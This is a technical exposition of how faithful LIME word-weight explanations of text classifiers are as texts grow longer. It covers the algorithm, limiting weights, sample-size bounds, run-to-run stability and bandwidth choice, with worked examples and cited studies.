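# How faithful are LIME explanations of text classifiers when the text has many words?

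## How does LIME explain a prediction about a text, and what would make the explanation faithful?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction of a machine-learning model at a time. Given a text and a classifier's output for it, LIME returns a short list of words from the text, each with a number. A positive number means that the word's presence raised the probability of the class in question, and a negative number means that it lowered it. LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It runs the classifier on thousands of copies of the text with words missing, then fits a small linear model to the outputs. The numbers in the list are the coefficients of that linear model.

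*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and showed how it can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. In one example, a support vector machine classifier was trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects.

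That diagnosis holds only if the listed words are the ones the classifier relied on. A long post can contain hundreds of distinct words, while a LIME list typically has six or ten. This section considers whether so short a list can describe what the classifier does with so many words. The answer matters because LIME is widely used. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that cited the 2016 work by January 2025, and they mention applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. They also catalogue dozens of modified versions of LIME. Only two of these are for text alone, against about twenty for tabular data (rows of named features such as age or income), so work on fixing LIME has mostly focused on other kinds of data.

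### How a classifier represents a text

A text classifier is a function f that takes a text and returns a probability for each class, say 0.35 for "positive review". LIME explains this function one class at a time.

Many classifiers need text converted into a list of numbers. The simplest conversion is the bag of words, which fixes a vocabulary of D words and describes each text by D counts, one for each word in the vocabulary. This discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical counts.

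TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) refines the counts so that common words such as "the" matter less. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give the version that usually accompanies LIME. The entry for word j is

mⱼvⱼ / √(Σₖ mₖ²vₖ²), with vⱼ = log((N + 1)/(Nⱼ + 1)) + 1,

where mⱼ is the number of times word j occurs in the text, N is the number of documents in the corpus, and Nⱼ is the number of those documents that contain word j. In a corpus of 9,999 documents, a word that occurs in every one has v = 1. A word that occurs in 99 of them has v = log 100 + 1, or about 5.6. The square root in the denominator scales every text to the same length, and this has a side effect for LIME: deleting one word changes the entries of all the words that stay. Mardaoui and Garreau note that the change can be drastic when many words go.

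TF-IDF is part of the classifier, though they describe it as LIME's first step. According to the software's reference documentation, *lime package*, LIME passes plain strings to a prediction function. That function may turn them into TF-IDF vectors, or into word embeddings for a neural network. In either case, LIME itself represents the text as a list with one entry for each distinct word, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent.

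### The algorithm, step by step

Let d be the number of distinct words in the text. For text, LIME then does the following.

1. It draws a whole number s between 1 and d, each equally likely. This is the number of words to delete.
2. It picks s of the d words at random and deletes every copy of each. If "good" occurs ten times and the draw includes "good", all ten copies go. The result is a perturbed document, and a vector z of d zeros and ones records which words it still contains.
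3. It sends the perturbed document to the model and stores the probability that comes back.
4. It gives the perturbed document a sample weight according to its cosine distance from the original. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, here z and a vector of d ones, and it works out to 1 − √(1 − s/d).
5. After n perturbed documents, it fits a linear model that predicts the stored probabilities from the vectors z. This linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficient for a word is the word weight.
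6. It keeps K words, refits the surrogate on those alone, and shows them to the user.

The sample weight in step 4 is exp(−distance²/(2ν²)), where the bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight of a perturbed document falls as more words are deleted. At the default of 0.25, an intact document has a weight of 1, and the weight falls to 0.98 when a tenth of the words are deleted, 0.50 when half are deleted, and 0.02 when nine tenths are deleted. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the weight depends only on the number of deletions, so deleting "the" and "of" lowers it exactly as much as deleting "not" and "recommend".

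The fit in step 5 is a ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares plus a penalty on large coefficients. Writing πᵢ for the sample weight of document i and yᵢ for the model's output on it, the regression chooses the intercept β₀ and the word weights β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ − β₀ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖².

The package sets λ to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that this value is too small to matter in their setting, because the sum grows with n, which is in the thousands, while the penalty grows with d, which is a few dozen in their texts.

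Ribeiro and colleagues derive the procedure from a more general aim. For a text x they define the explanation ξ(x) as the solution of

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

G is a family of models simple enough to show to a person, L measures how badly a candidate g reproduces f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. For text they take G to be the linear models and L to be the weighted squared error,

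L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z)(f(z) − g(z′))²,

where the sum runs over the perturbed documents z and z′ is the vector of zeros and ones for z. The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, which makes it a hard cap. Finding the best K words exactly is out of reach. For K = 10 and d = 150 there are more than 10¹⁵ possible lists. So the 2016 paper picks the words with the Lasso (a regression that drives many coefficients to zero) before fitting the weights, and the package by default uses other shortcuts that depend on K.

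The objective favors explanations that agree with f on perturbed documents and list few words, but no term in it compares the word weights with how the model arrives at its output.

Most users never change the package's settings for text, so it is worth having them in one place.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed documents (n) | 5,000 | Number of queries to the model |
| Words shown (K) | 10 | Upper limit on the length of the list |
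| Bandwidth (ν) | 25 in the code, 0.25 here | Influence of heavily cut documents |
| Distance | Cosine | Input to the sample weights |
| Surrogate | Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Source of the word weights |
| Repeated words | One input per distinct word | All copies of a word go together |
| Score | R² | Agreement between surrogate and model |

The two bandwidth values describe the same setting, because the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

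The number of samples, 5,000, is the same for a fifteen-word comment and a news article with 600 distinct words. Speed was never much of an obstacle with simple classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees with 5,000 samples. They used 15,000 samples in their simulated experiments on product reviews.

### A six-word review by hand

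Suppose a toy classifier computes the probability of "positive" as 0.50, plus 0.30 if "great" is present, minus 0.40 if "boring" is present, and minus 0.05 if "plot" is present. The review "great cast but a boring plot" gets 0.35. LIME has access only to the classifier's outputs, not to this rule. Here are the original and six perturbed documents.

| Document | Deleted words | Sample weight | Output |
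|---|---|---|---|
| great cast but a boring plot | none | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| great cast but boring plot | a | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| great cast but a plot | boring | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| cast but boring plot | great, a | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| great cast a boring | but, plot | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| great a plot | cast, but, boring | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| but boring | great, cast, a, plot | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Deleting "a" leaves the output at 0.35, so "a" has a weight of 0. Deleting "boring" raises the output by 0.40, so "boring" has a weight of −0.40. Deleting "great" and "a" together lowers the output by 0.30, and since "a" contributes nothing, "great" has a weight of +0.30.

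No row isolates the remaining words, "cast", "but" and "plot". Deleting "but" and "plot" raises the output by 0.05, so their weights sum to −0.05. Deleting "cast", "but" and "boring" raises it by 0.40, the same as deleting "boring" alone, so the weights of "cast" and "but" sum to 0. In the last row, the output falls by 0.25. Deleting "great" lowers it by 0.30, so the weights of "cast" and "plot" must sum to −0.05. The only weights that satisfy all three conditions are 0 for "cast", 0 for "but" and −0.05 for "plot". The intercept is 0.50, and the surrogate has recovered the rule.

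The hand calculation was easy because the toy classifier adds up word scores, so one set of coefficients fits every row exactly and the sample weights don't affect the answer. Real classifiers produce rows that conflict. Deleting "boring" might raise the output by 0.40 in one document and by 0.15 in another, and the regression then returns a compromise in which documents with fewer words deleted count for more. The hand calculation also ignores the ridge penalty, which would shrink the coefficients visibly with seven rows but hardly at all with 5,000.

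If the user sets K = 2, LIME keeps "boring" and "great" and refits. With many samples, their weights stay within 0.01 of −0.40 and +0.30. The small effect of "plot" goes mostly into the intercept, and the surrogate's value for the full review rises from 0.35 to about 0.37. With six words, leaving out a minor one changes the explanation very little.

### Which number is high in "high-dimensional"?

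People often call text data high-dimensional, and for LIME the phrase could refer to any of four quantities:

- D, the number of words in the classifier's vocabulary;
- d, the number of distinct words in the explained text;
- K, the number of words in the list that the user gets;
- n, the number of perturbed documents.

The calculation above would be the same if the toy classifier had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. D would be 20,000, but the regression would still have six inputs and an intercept, because LIME only deletes words from the review and never inserts any of the other 19,994. A large D therefore doesn't make the regression harder. For the same reason, LIME can't attribute a prediction to the absence of a word. If a classifier treats the absence of "refund" from a complaint as evidence, LIME's list for that complaint can't include "refund".

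The number of distinct words, d, grows more slowly than the text because repeats count once. (The package also has an option, meant for classifiers that use word order, that treats each occurrence as a separate input, which makes d the full word count.) Six distinct words allow 64 combinations of present and absent words, which 5,000 samples can cover many times over, but 150 distinct words allow about 10⁴⁵. A linear surrogate does not need samples of every combination, since it has only 151 coefficients to estimate, but the number of samples that theory can guarantee to be enough rises very steeply with d.

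A long text also lowers the ratio of K to d. A ten-word explanation covers most of a text with fifteen words, but less than 2% of one with 600. So a claim that LIME struggles with "high-dimensional text" could mean that n is too small for d, or that K is too small for d. More queries help only with the first problem.

### Three things that "faithful" can mean

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to have local fidelity, meaning that it must match the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. Local fidelity could refer to any of three measurable properties, and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

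Surrogate fit is how closely the surrogate matches the model on the perturbed documents. The package reports it as R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than a constant. Calculating it takes little extra computation because LIME already has the outputs it needs, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing such an estimate to the user. They also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the explained text, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A low R² can reveal this problem.

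Attribution accuracy is how closely the word weights match the contributions that follow from the model's own structure. For the toy classifier, those contributions are +0.30, −0.40 and −0.05, so LIME's list can be checked against them. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network, so researchers test attribution accuracy with transparent models or rules they plant themselves. The 2016 paper ran such a test with classifiers that used at most ten words for any review.

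Behavioural accuracy is how well the explanation predicts what the model will do when somebody changes the text. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of it with simulated users. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and deleted them from each review to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. The simulated user had to judge whether it would change using only the explanation's surrogate model. Behavioural accuracy comes closest to what people want from an explanation in practice, but the result depends heavily on which changes one tries.

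These can be far apart on a longer text. Suppose a review has 101 distinct words, and a classifier's output is 0.10, plus 0.40 for "excellent", plus 0.004 for each of the other 100 words. The full review gets 0.90. At the default K = 10, LIME lists "excellent" and nine of the other words. The choice of those nine is nearly arbitrary because all 100 contribute equally. With the default bandwidth and many samples, the regression gives an R² of about 0.97.

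By that measure the surrogate fits very well, but most of its attributions are inaccurate. The weight for "excellent" is close to the truth, at about 0.43 instead of 0.40. The nine minor words in the list, however, get weights of about 0.03 each, some seven times their real contribution of 0.004, and the 91 words outside the list get no weight. The inflation comes from the sampling. LIME randomly draws the number of words to remove from each perturbed document, so a document that keeps one particular word tends to keep many others. The presence of the nine words therefore indicates how much of the text is left, and their weights include most of the effect of the other 91.

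Behavioural accuracy in this example depends on the edit. If somebody deletes words at random, the surrogate predicts the new output well, because it was trained on that kind of change. If somebody deletes the 91 unlisted words and keeps the ten on the list, the explanation predicts no change, but the classifier's output falls from 0.90 to about 0.54.

The literature often mixes these meanings. Knab and colleagues describe LIME's "fidelity issue" as a surrogate that may not capture the model's behaviour, so that its explanations do not fully reflect how the model decides. That definition treats poor surrogate fit as the source of poor attribution, but in the 101-word review the attribution was poor even though the surrogate fit well. Their survey also lists correctness (whether the explanation accurately represents the model's decision process) and completeness (how much of the model's behaviour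 it captures) as separate properties to test. It found that LIME research has no agreed standard for evaluation and that half of the methods covered had no public code. A reported "fidelity" score for LIME may therefore be an R² on perturbed documents, a comparison with known contributions, or a test on edited texts. In the 101-word review, an R² of 0.97 would not have shown how the explanation performed on the other two measures.

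## What do LIME's word weights estimate, and how many samples does a long text need?

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text give slightly different word weights. As the number of perturbed documents grows, the weights settle at fixed values. An explanation can therefore go wrong because the fixed values describe the classifier badly, or because a run of 5,000 samples gives weights far from them. Mardaoui and Garreau studied both problems in what they present as the first theoretical analysis of LIME for text. They found exact formulas for the fixed values, which look good on simple models. They could prove only a very weak guarantee for the number of samples needed, but their formulas also lead to a much more useful estimate.

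### The values that the weights approach

Suppose LIME fits its regression to all d distinct words of a text, with no ridge penalty. As n grows, the word weights converge to a vector that depends only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. Let x be a random perturbed document, with its sample weight π and its list z of zeros and ones as before, and let E stand for the average over all the random deletions that LIME could make. The limit of the weight for word j is

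βⱼ = (1/c) · { σ₁ E[π f(x)] + σ₂ E[π zⱼ f(x)] + σ₃ Σₖ≠ⱼ E[π zₖ f(x)] }.

The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend on d and the bandwidth, not on the model. The formula depends on the model only through its average output over all perturbed documents, over those that keep word j, and, for each other word, over those that keep that word. Two classifiers that give the same output for every shortened version of a review therefore get the same explanation for that review, even if they differ on other reviews.

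The formula is also linear in f. If a model is the sum of two simpler models, its limiting weights are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so LIME's limit for the forest is the average of its limits for the trees. Mardaoui and Garreau checked linearity by adding two random forests together. LIME's weights for the combined model matched the sum of its weights for each forest, apart from sampling noise. Linearity makes the theory useful beyond toy cases, because the limiting weights for a model built this way can be calculated from those of its simpler parts.

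The constants are hard to read, but they simplify when the bandwidth is so wide that all perturbed documents count equally. For a long text the weight is then approximately

βⱼ ≈ 3 · { E[f(x) | word j present] − average over all words k of E[f(x) | word k present] }.

LIME compares the model's mean output on documents that keep word j with the average of this quantity over the words of the text. (Including word j in that average makes a difference only of order 1/d.) A word gets a large positive weight if the model's output tends to be higher when that word is present than when other words are present.

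The comparison with other words is needed because, as in the earlier 101-word review, a document that keeps one word tends to keep many others. Two particular words survive together in about a third of the perturbed documents, compared with a quarter if deletions were independent. Documents that keep "the" are therefore more likely to keep "excellent", so the model's mean output is higher than usual when "the" is present, even if "the" itself has no effect on the output. Subtracting the average over all words removes this shared effect.

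The formula also shows that a LIME weight measures a word's effect in a partial text. A document that keeps word j keeps on average about two thirds of the other words under a wide bandwidth, and about three quarters at the default bandwidth. The word's effect in the full text is the same if the model adds up word scores, but can differ for other models.

### A one-word detector and a linear model

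Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a complaint contains "refund" and 0 otherwise. Its mean output on documents that keep "refund" is 1. On documents that keep some other word, "refund" is also kept two thirds of the time, so the mean output is 2/3. LIME's weight for "refund" is three times the difference, or 1. For any other word, the difference is about zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau show that this holds exactly at every bandwidth and text length, with a weight of 1 for the word the model detects and 0 for all the others. This is because a linear surrogate can reproduce a one-word detector perfectly, and least squares finds the perfect fit. The same reasoning covers the six-word review from earlier and any model that adds up a fixed score for each word present. It applies to a complaint with 600 distinct words as well as to one with six, provided that LIME fits all 600 coefficients. For rules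 that need several words at once, they find large weights on the words in the rule and weights of order 1/d on the others.

Their second result concerns models that are linear in TF-IDF, with output Σⱼ λⱼφⱼ, where φⱼ is the TF-IDF entry of word j and λⱼ its coefficient. A natural measure of what word j contributes is the product λⱼφⱼ. Under a wide bandwidth, LIME's limit is about

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 · λⱼφⱼ.

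A word with a coefficient of 0.8 and a TF-IDF entry of 0.25 contributes 0.20, but LIME gives it a weight of about 0.27. The extra 36% comes from TF-IDF's rescaling, which raises the entries of the surviving words when LIME deletes others. In documents that keep word j, deletions remove about a third of the total squared TF-IDF on average, which raises word j's entry by a factor of about 1/√(2/3), or 1.22. In documents that also keep a second given word, deletions remove only about a quarter, and the factor is about 1/√(3/4), or 1.15. Word j survives in two thirds of the documents that keep the second word, so the general formula becomes 3 × 1.22 − 3 × (2/3) × 1.15, or about 1.36.

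A constant factor does little harm because it preserves the order of the words and the ratios between their weights. Mardaoui and Garreau compared the prediction with 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, using a linear model with random coefficients, and found a very good match. The match surprised them because the runs used the default bandwidth, while the derivation assumes a wide one. At a bandwidth of 0.05, one fifth of the default, the approximation became unreliable.

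The random coefficients in that test may have made the formula look more accurate than it is, though. For each weight, the approximation drops d terms of order 1/d, one for each of the text's d words. These terms mostly cancel when the coefficients are randomly positive or negative, but they add up when most words push the prediction in the same direction.

The paper doesn't cover the extreme case in which all words have the same TF-IDF entry and the same coefficient, but it is easy to calculate. If a perturbed document keeps a fraction u of the words, the rescaling makes the model's output √u times its output on the full text, so a document with half of the words still gets 71% of the output. The best straight line through that curve has a slope of 0.80 times the full output under a wide bandwidth, and about 0.65 times at the default. Each word then gets 0.80 or about 0.65 times its contribution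 instead of 1.36 times. LIME's weights for a linear TF-IDF model are therefore most trustworthy when a few words dominate or when positive and negative evidence roughly balance, and least trustworthy when a long text is full of weak evidence for one class.

The result is also limited to models whose output is linear in TF-IDF. A logistic regression classifier adds up weighted entries in the same way, but then passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. LIME normally explains that probability, so the factor of 1.36 does not apply to it directly.

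### What the analysis leaves out

The theory's biggest omission is the step that cuts the list to K words, which LIME performs before the user sees the weights. Mardaoui and Garreau switched this step off in all of their experiments, so every distinct word got a weight. They call this the only difference from the default software, but it is a large one for long texts. In the 101-word review, the full regression would return every word's contribution exactly. The sevenfold inflation of the minor words' weights comes entirely from discarding 91 words and refitting.

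The paper also ignores the ridge penalty, which is reasonable even for long texts. By direct calculation, with 5,000 samples and the default bandwidth, a penalty of 1 shrinks the differences between word weights by roughly 0.2%, and this figure barely changes with d.

Earlier work proved that, for tabular data, LIME gives a weight of zero to any feature the model does not use. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this desirable property for text, even from the simplified formula.

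Finally, one-word detectors, small decision trees and linear models are a long way from the neural networks for which people most need explanations.

### A classifier with attention

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended the analysis to a small neural network built on attention, the mechanism at the centre of modern language models. In their classifier, each position t in the text has a value vector vₜ, which depends on the word and its position, and an attention score aₜ. The scores are positive and add up to 1. The network averages the value vectors, weighted by attention, and a final linear layer W turns this average into a single number. If the number is positive, the network classifies the review as positive. The full network does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and averages the results.

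For this model, deleting a word means replacing it with a placeholder token that stands for an unknown word. Let a′ₜ and v′ₜ be the attention score and value vector of the placeholder at position t, in a text made up entirely of placeholders. With one head, LIME's limiting weight for the word at position t is approximately

βₜ ≈ (3/2) · W(aₜvₜ − a′ₜv′ₜ).

LIME's weight for a word compares what the word adds to the output with what the placeholder would add in the same place. This relates the weight to the network's parameters, and it is the closest thing to a proof of attribution accuracy for an attention model.

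The result bears on an old dispute over whether attention scores are explanations in themselves. If the final layer maps a word's value vector to zero, the word's term in the formula above is zero, and the word adds nothing to the output even if its attention score is high. Attention scores are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the predicted class. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an illustration, "popular" had the highest attention score, but no other method ranked it first. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and one gradient-based method showed that it made a positive prediction less likely.

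The formula also shows that LIME can miss an important word. If the placeholder contributes as much as the word it replaces, LIME gives that word a weight near zero, however large its contribution. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the placeholder should be chosen carefully.

The overall factor of 3/2 is less certain than the rest of the formula. If all the attention scores are equal, the network is a sum with one term per position, and least squares must recover that sum with a factor of 1. The factor is the same for every word, so it changes the size of the weights but not their order.

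Lopardo and colleagues show that the formula closely matches the weights from actual LIME runs, with default settings, on a negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. Over their whole test set, the average distance between LIME's weights and the formula was 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. This distance adds up the errors of all the words in a review, so it is hard to judge without knowing how large the weights were.

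The proof assumes that no word occurs twice and that the text is long but much shorter than the longest text the network accepts. The experiments suggest that some repetition does no harm and that a few dozen tokens are long enough. The network's single layer is a more serious restriction, because Lopardo and colleagues warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. The network also lacks the extra non-linear steps of practical models. There is no comparable formula for a twelve-layer model such as BERT.

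### A guarantee that requires 10⁹⁴ samples

All of these results describe the limit of infinitely many samples. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove how many samples are enough to get close to it. Let M be the largest absolute value that the model can return, which is 1 for a probability. With probability at least 1 − η, the vector of estimated weights lies within a distance ε of the limit, provided that

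n ≥ 2⁹ · 70⁴ · M² · d⁹ · exp(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε².

The theorem takes the larger of this expression and a second one, which is smaller at the settings considered here. The number of samples needed grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words requires over 500 times as many samples. It grows even faster as the bandwidth ν shrinks.

The guarantee is useless at LIME's default settings because it requires far more than the 5,000 samples LIME takes. With ν = 0.25, the exponential factor is exp(160), or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, a text with 20 distinct words needs about 10⁹⁴ samples, and a text with 200 needs about 10¹⁰³. A wide bandwidth reduces the exponential factor to 1, but the text with 20 distinct words still needs about 5 × 10²⁴ samples.

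The theorem shows that this many samples are enough, but not whether far fewer would do, so it doesn't establish that LIME's weights are hopelessly noisy. Far fewer would do for the 20-word text. Twenty words allow only about a million combinations of present and absent words, and running the model on each of them would be enough to calculate the limiting weights exactly.

Much of the excess comes from one step in the proof. This step uses an upper limit on the size of an inverse matrix, and that size measures how strongly errors in the sampled averages can affect the weights. For 20 words at the default bandwidth, the limit is about 10²¹, but calculating the size directly gives about 30. The required number of samples grows with the fourth power of this quantity. Even with the correct value, the same proof would require more than 10¹⁵ samples, so its other steps must be very loose as well.

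Mardaoui and Garreau conjecture that the dependence on d is too pessimistic, and they report an experiment on a longer review in which the weights matched the theory as closely as before. However, the paper gives the number of distinct words in that review as 52 in the text and 537 in the figure caption. The experiment is good evidence about long texts only if 537 is correct.

The number of samples still matters. For a review with 29 distinct words, the weights varied wildly from run to run when LIME used 50 samples instead of the default 5,000. With 8,000 samples, they were closer to the values the theory predicts than with the default.

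### The sampling error of a single weight

A rough estimate of the error is more useful here than a guarantee. The calculation below applies the textbook formula for the standard error of a regression coefficient to LIME's sampling method. It is not in the published analyses.

The noise comes from the part of the classifier's output that the linear surrogate can't reproduce, since the classifier always gives the same output for the same document. Each perturbed document has a residual, which is the difference between the model's output and the best linear prediction, and a different random draw of documents gives a different set of residuals. A user can estimate the standard deviation of the residuals, s, from the R² that the software reports. For example, if the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and R² is 0.75, then s is 0.2 × √(1 − 0.75), or 0.1.

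In least squares, the variance of a coefficient is s² divided by n times the variance of its input that the other inputs cannot predict. Suppose the bandwidth is wide. A perturbed document then keeps a fraction u of the words, with u spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a long text, the other words reveal u almost exactly. Given u, word j is present with probability u, so the variance of its presence is u(1 − u). The average of u(1 − u) for u between 0 and 1 is 1/6. Hence

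standard error of a word weight ≈ s · √(6/n).

With n = 5,000 and s = 0.1, the standard error of a weight is 0.0035. Mardaoui and Garreau's matrix formulas give the same factor of 6 for long texts and slightly less for short ones. At the default bandwidth the factor is about 8.2, which raises the standard error by less than a fifth, to 0.0040. In the theorem, by contrast, the default bandwidth multiplied the number of samples required by 10⁶⁹.

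The number of words does not appear in the formula, so for a given s, a weight in a 600-word article is as precise as a weight in a 20-word comment. But the effect being measured usually shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose that the words of a text together raise the output by 0.5, in equal shares. With 20 words, each contributes 0.025, about seven times the standard error. With 200 words, each contributes 0.0025, which is less than the standard error. The table shows how quickly a word's contribution falls relative to its standard error, and how many samples each text would need for that contribution to reach twice the standard error.

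| Distinct words | Contribution of each word | Multiple of the standard error at n = 5,000 | Samples needed to reach twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 7.2 | 400 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 2.9 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.4 | 9,600 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.7 | 38,000 |
| 600 | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 350,000 |

When evidence is spread evenly, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of distinct words. This requires a lot of computation for a large neural network, but the growth is far slower than the ninth power.

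With 5,000 samples of a 200-word text, nearly a quarter of the words would get a weight with the wrong sign, and their ranking would be mostly chance. The samples would still be enough to estimate the words' combined contribution accurately. By the same method, the sum of all 200 weights has a standard error of s√(12/n), or 0.0049, against a true value of 0.5.

LIME is more reliable when the classifier's evidence is concentrated in a few words. If one word in the 600-word article raises the output by 0.3, its weight is more than 80 times the standard error, and LIME will find it in every run. Whether 5,000 samples are enough therefore depends more on how widely the evidence is spread across words than on the length of the text.

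The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- LIME fits all d words, with no selection step and a negligible ridge penalty.
- n is much larger than d.
- The residuals are about equally large for lightly and heavily cut documents.
- s stays at 0.1 as the text gets longer.

The last two are doubtful for real classifiers. A classifier may behave erratically on texts that have lost most of their words, and s may rise or fall with length. A model that adds up word scores has no residuals, so s is zero and LIME recovers even a weight of 0.0008 once it has a few more samples than words. The estimate also measures only the distance to the limiting weights, not any error in those weights.

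### How much do explanations change from run to run?

Few researchers have measured how much LIME's choice of words varies between runs on the same text. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recorded which words it selected. They used two naive Bayes classifiers (simple models that treat words as independent pieces of evidence). Each classifier separated one pair of newsgroups, and their test accuracies were 91% and 92%. For one post in the electronics and cryptography task, LIME chose the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", in all 100 runs. In the atheism and Christianity task, where LIME had to choose six words, the selection differed between runs.

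We would expect this pattern if a few words have much larger weights than the rest in the first post, while in the others several words have similar weights near the cutoff for selection. This can't be confirmed from the paper, which gives neither the lengths of the posts nor the weights of the words. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that many of the frequently selected words were uninformative. They treat this as a reason to doubt the credibility of the model, and it may well be one, but it is not evidence of sampling error. The classifiers had kept common words such as "the" in their vocabulary and could have relied on them.

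Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary when the text stays the same. They explained predictions of three transformer classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) using between 1,000 and 7,000 samples, and compared each explanation with the one for the default of 5,000. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which compares two ranked lists, gives the most weight to agreement near the top, and scores identical lists at 100%.

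| Texts | Mean similarity | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-bias data | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

The film reviews are the longest texts and have the least stable explanations. Burger and colleagues attribute this to length, arguing that a longer document needs more samples to train the surrogate. The standard-error calculation somewhat supports this, since evidence in a long review is often spread over many words. But the three collections also differ in subject and classification task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would vary the length of the same texts and hold everything else constant.

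Part of the disagreement in these percentages comes from the smaller runs, since by the formula above a run with 1,000 samples is about 2.2 times as noisy as one with 5,000. Burger and colleagues found that stability improved with the number of samples and then levelled off. For the film reviews, small changes in n still produced clearly different explanations when n was below about 4,000. They criticise earlier work for using only 500 samples, which made LIME look much less stable than it is at its default sample size.

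Harmless changes could also produce a similarity of 71.5%. If two words have nearly equal weights, a tiny error can swap their places, and this lowers the rank-biased overlap even though both explanations describe the classifier equally well. By the same calculation as before, the difference between two word weights has a standard error of about 0.005 when s is 0.1 and n is the default, so LIME can't reliably order two words whose weights differ by less than about 0.01. In a film review with a hundred or more distinct words, many pairs are likely to be that close.

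Burger and colleagues leave the cause of the instability open. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), who introduced *GLIME*, a modified version of LIME, explain instability for images by arguing that most samples get such tiny weights that the ridge penalty dominates the fit. This explanation fits text poorly, because in their formula an image with half of its 20 segments missing has a sample weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, while a text with half of its words missing has a weight of 0.50. For text, the likelier causes are a classifier that a linear surrogate fits badly and a large number of words with nearly equal weights.

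## How close to the original text are the documents LIME learns from?

More samples bring the word weights closer to their limiting values, but those values depend on which perturbed documents LIME draws and how much weight it gives each one. LIME is meant to explain a prediction locally, but for a long text most of the perturbed documents are far from the original, and the sample weights only partly correct for this.

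### How much of the text is missing

For each perturbed document, LIME chooses how many distinct words to delete, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. On average, a perturbed document therefore lacks about half of the original's distinct words. If a review has 200 distinct words and LIME generates 5,000 perturbed documents, about 25 lack exactly one word, about 250 lack ten or fewer, and about 25 are empty.

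The 25 single deletions involve about 24 different words. LIME never deletes any of the other 176 alone, so it estimates their weights from documents that lack other words too. On average, LIME deletes a given word alone n/d² times, which is 12.5 times with 20 distinct words, about once with 70, and 0.125 times with 200.

LIME weights its samples to reduce the influence of documents far from the original. At the default bandwidth, it gives almost no weight to the most heavily cut documents, but nearly equal weights to the lightly cut ones. In the 200-word review, a document missing 20 words counts almost as much as one missing a single word. After weighting, documents still lack about 30% of the words on average, and those missing more than half supply about 18% of the total weight.

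Measuring the exact effect of deleting each of the 200 words from the full review takes only 201 queries. But if a review contains both "excellent" and "superb", removing either one may leave the output unchanged, so both words would seem irrelevant. Sampling further from the original can reveal that they matter. The right distance depends on the model and the question, but LIME uses the same default for all of them.

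### What the bandwidth changes

In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, changing only the bandwidth changes the sign of a word's weight. The weight of "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The documentation of ELI5, a software library with its own version of LIME for text, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations.

A short calculation, which goes beyond the published analyses, shows how this can happen in a long text. Let Δ(u) be the average change in the model's output when word j joins a document that keeps a share u of the other words. With many samples, and apart from terms of order 1/d, LIME's weight for the word is

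βⱼ ≈ ∫ π(u) u(1 − u) Δ(u) du / ∫ π(u) u(1 − u) du,

where π(u) is the sample weight of a document that keeps a share u of its words, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The weight is an average of the word's effects in documents cut to different degrees. The factor u(1 − u) is the variance of the word's presence, which also appeared in the standard error. It is small when u is close to 1, because LIME then has few documents without word j for comparison. The word's effect in the full text is Δ(1), and at that point the factor is zero whatever the bandwidth.

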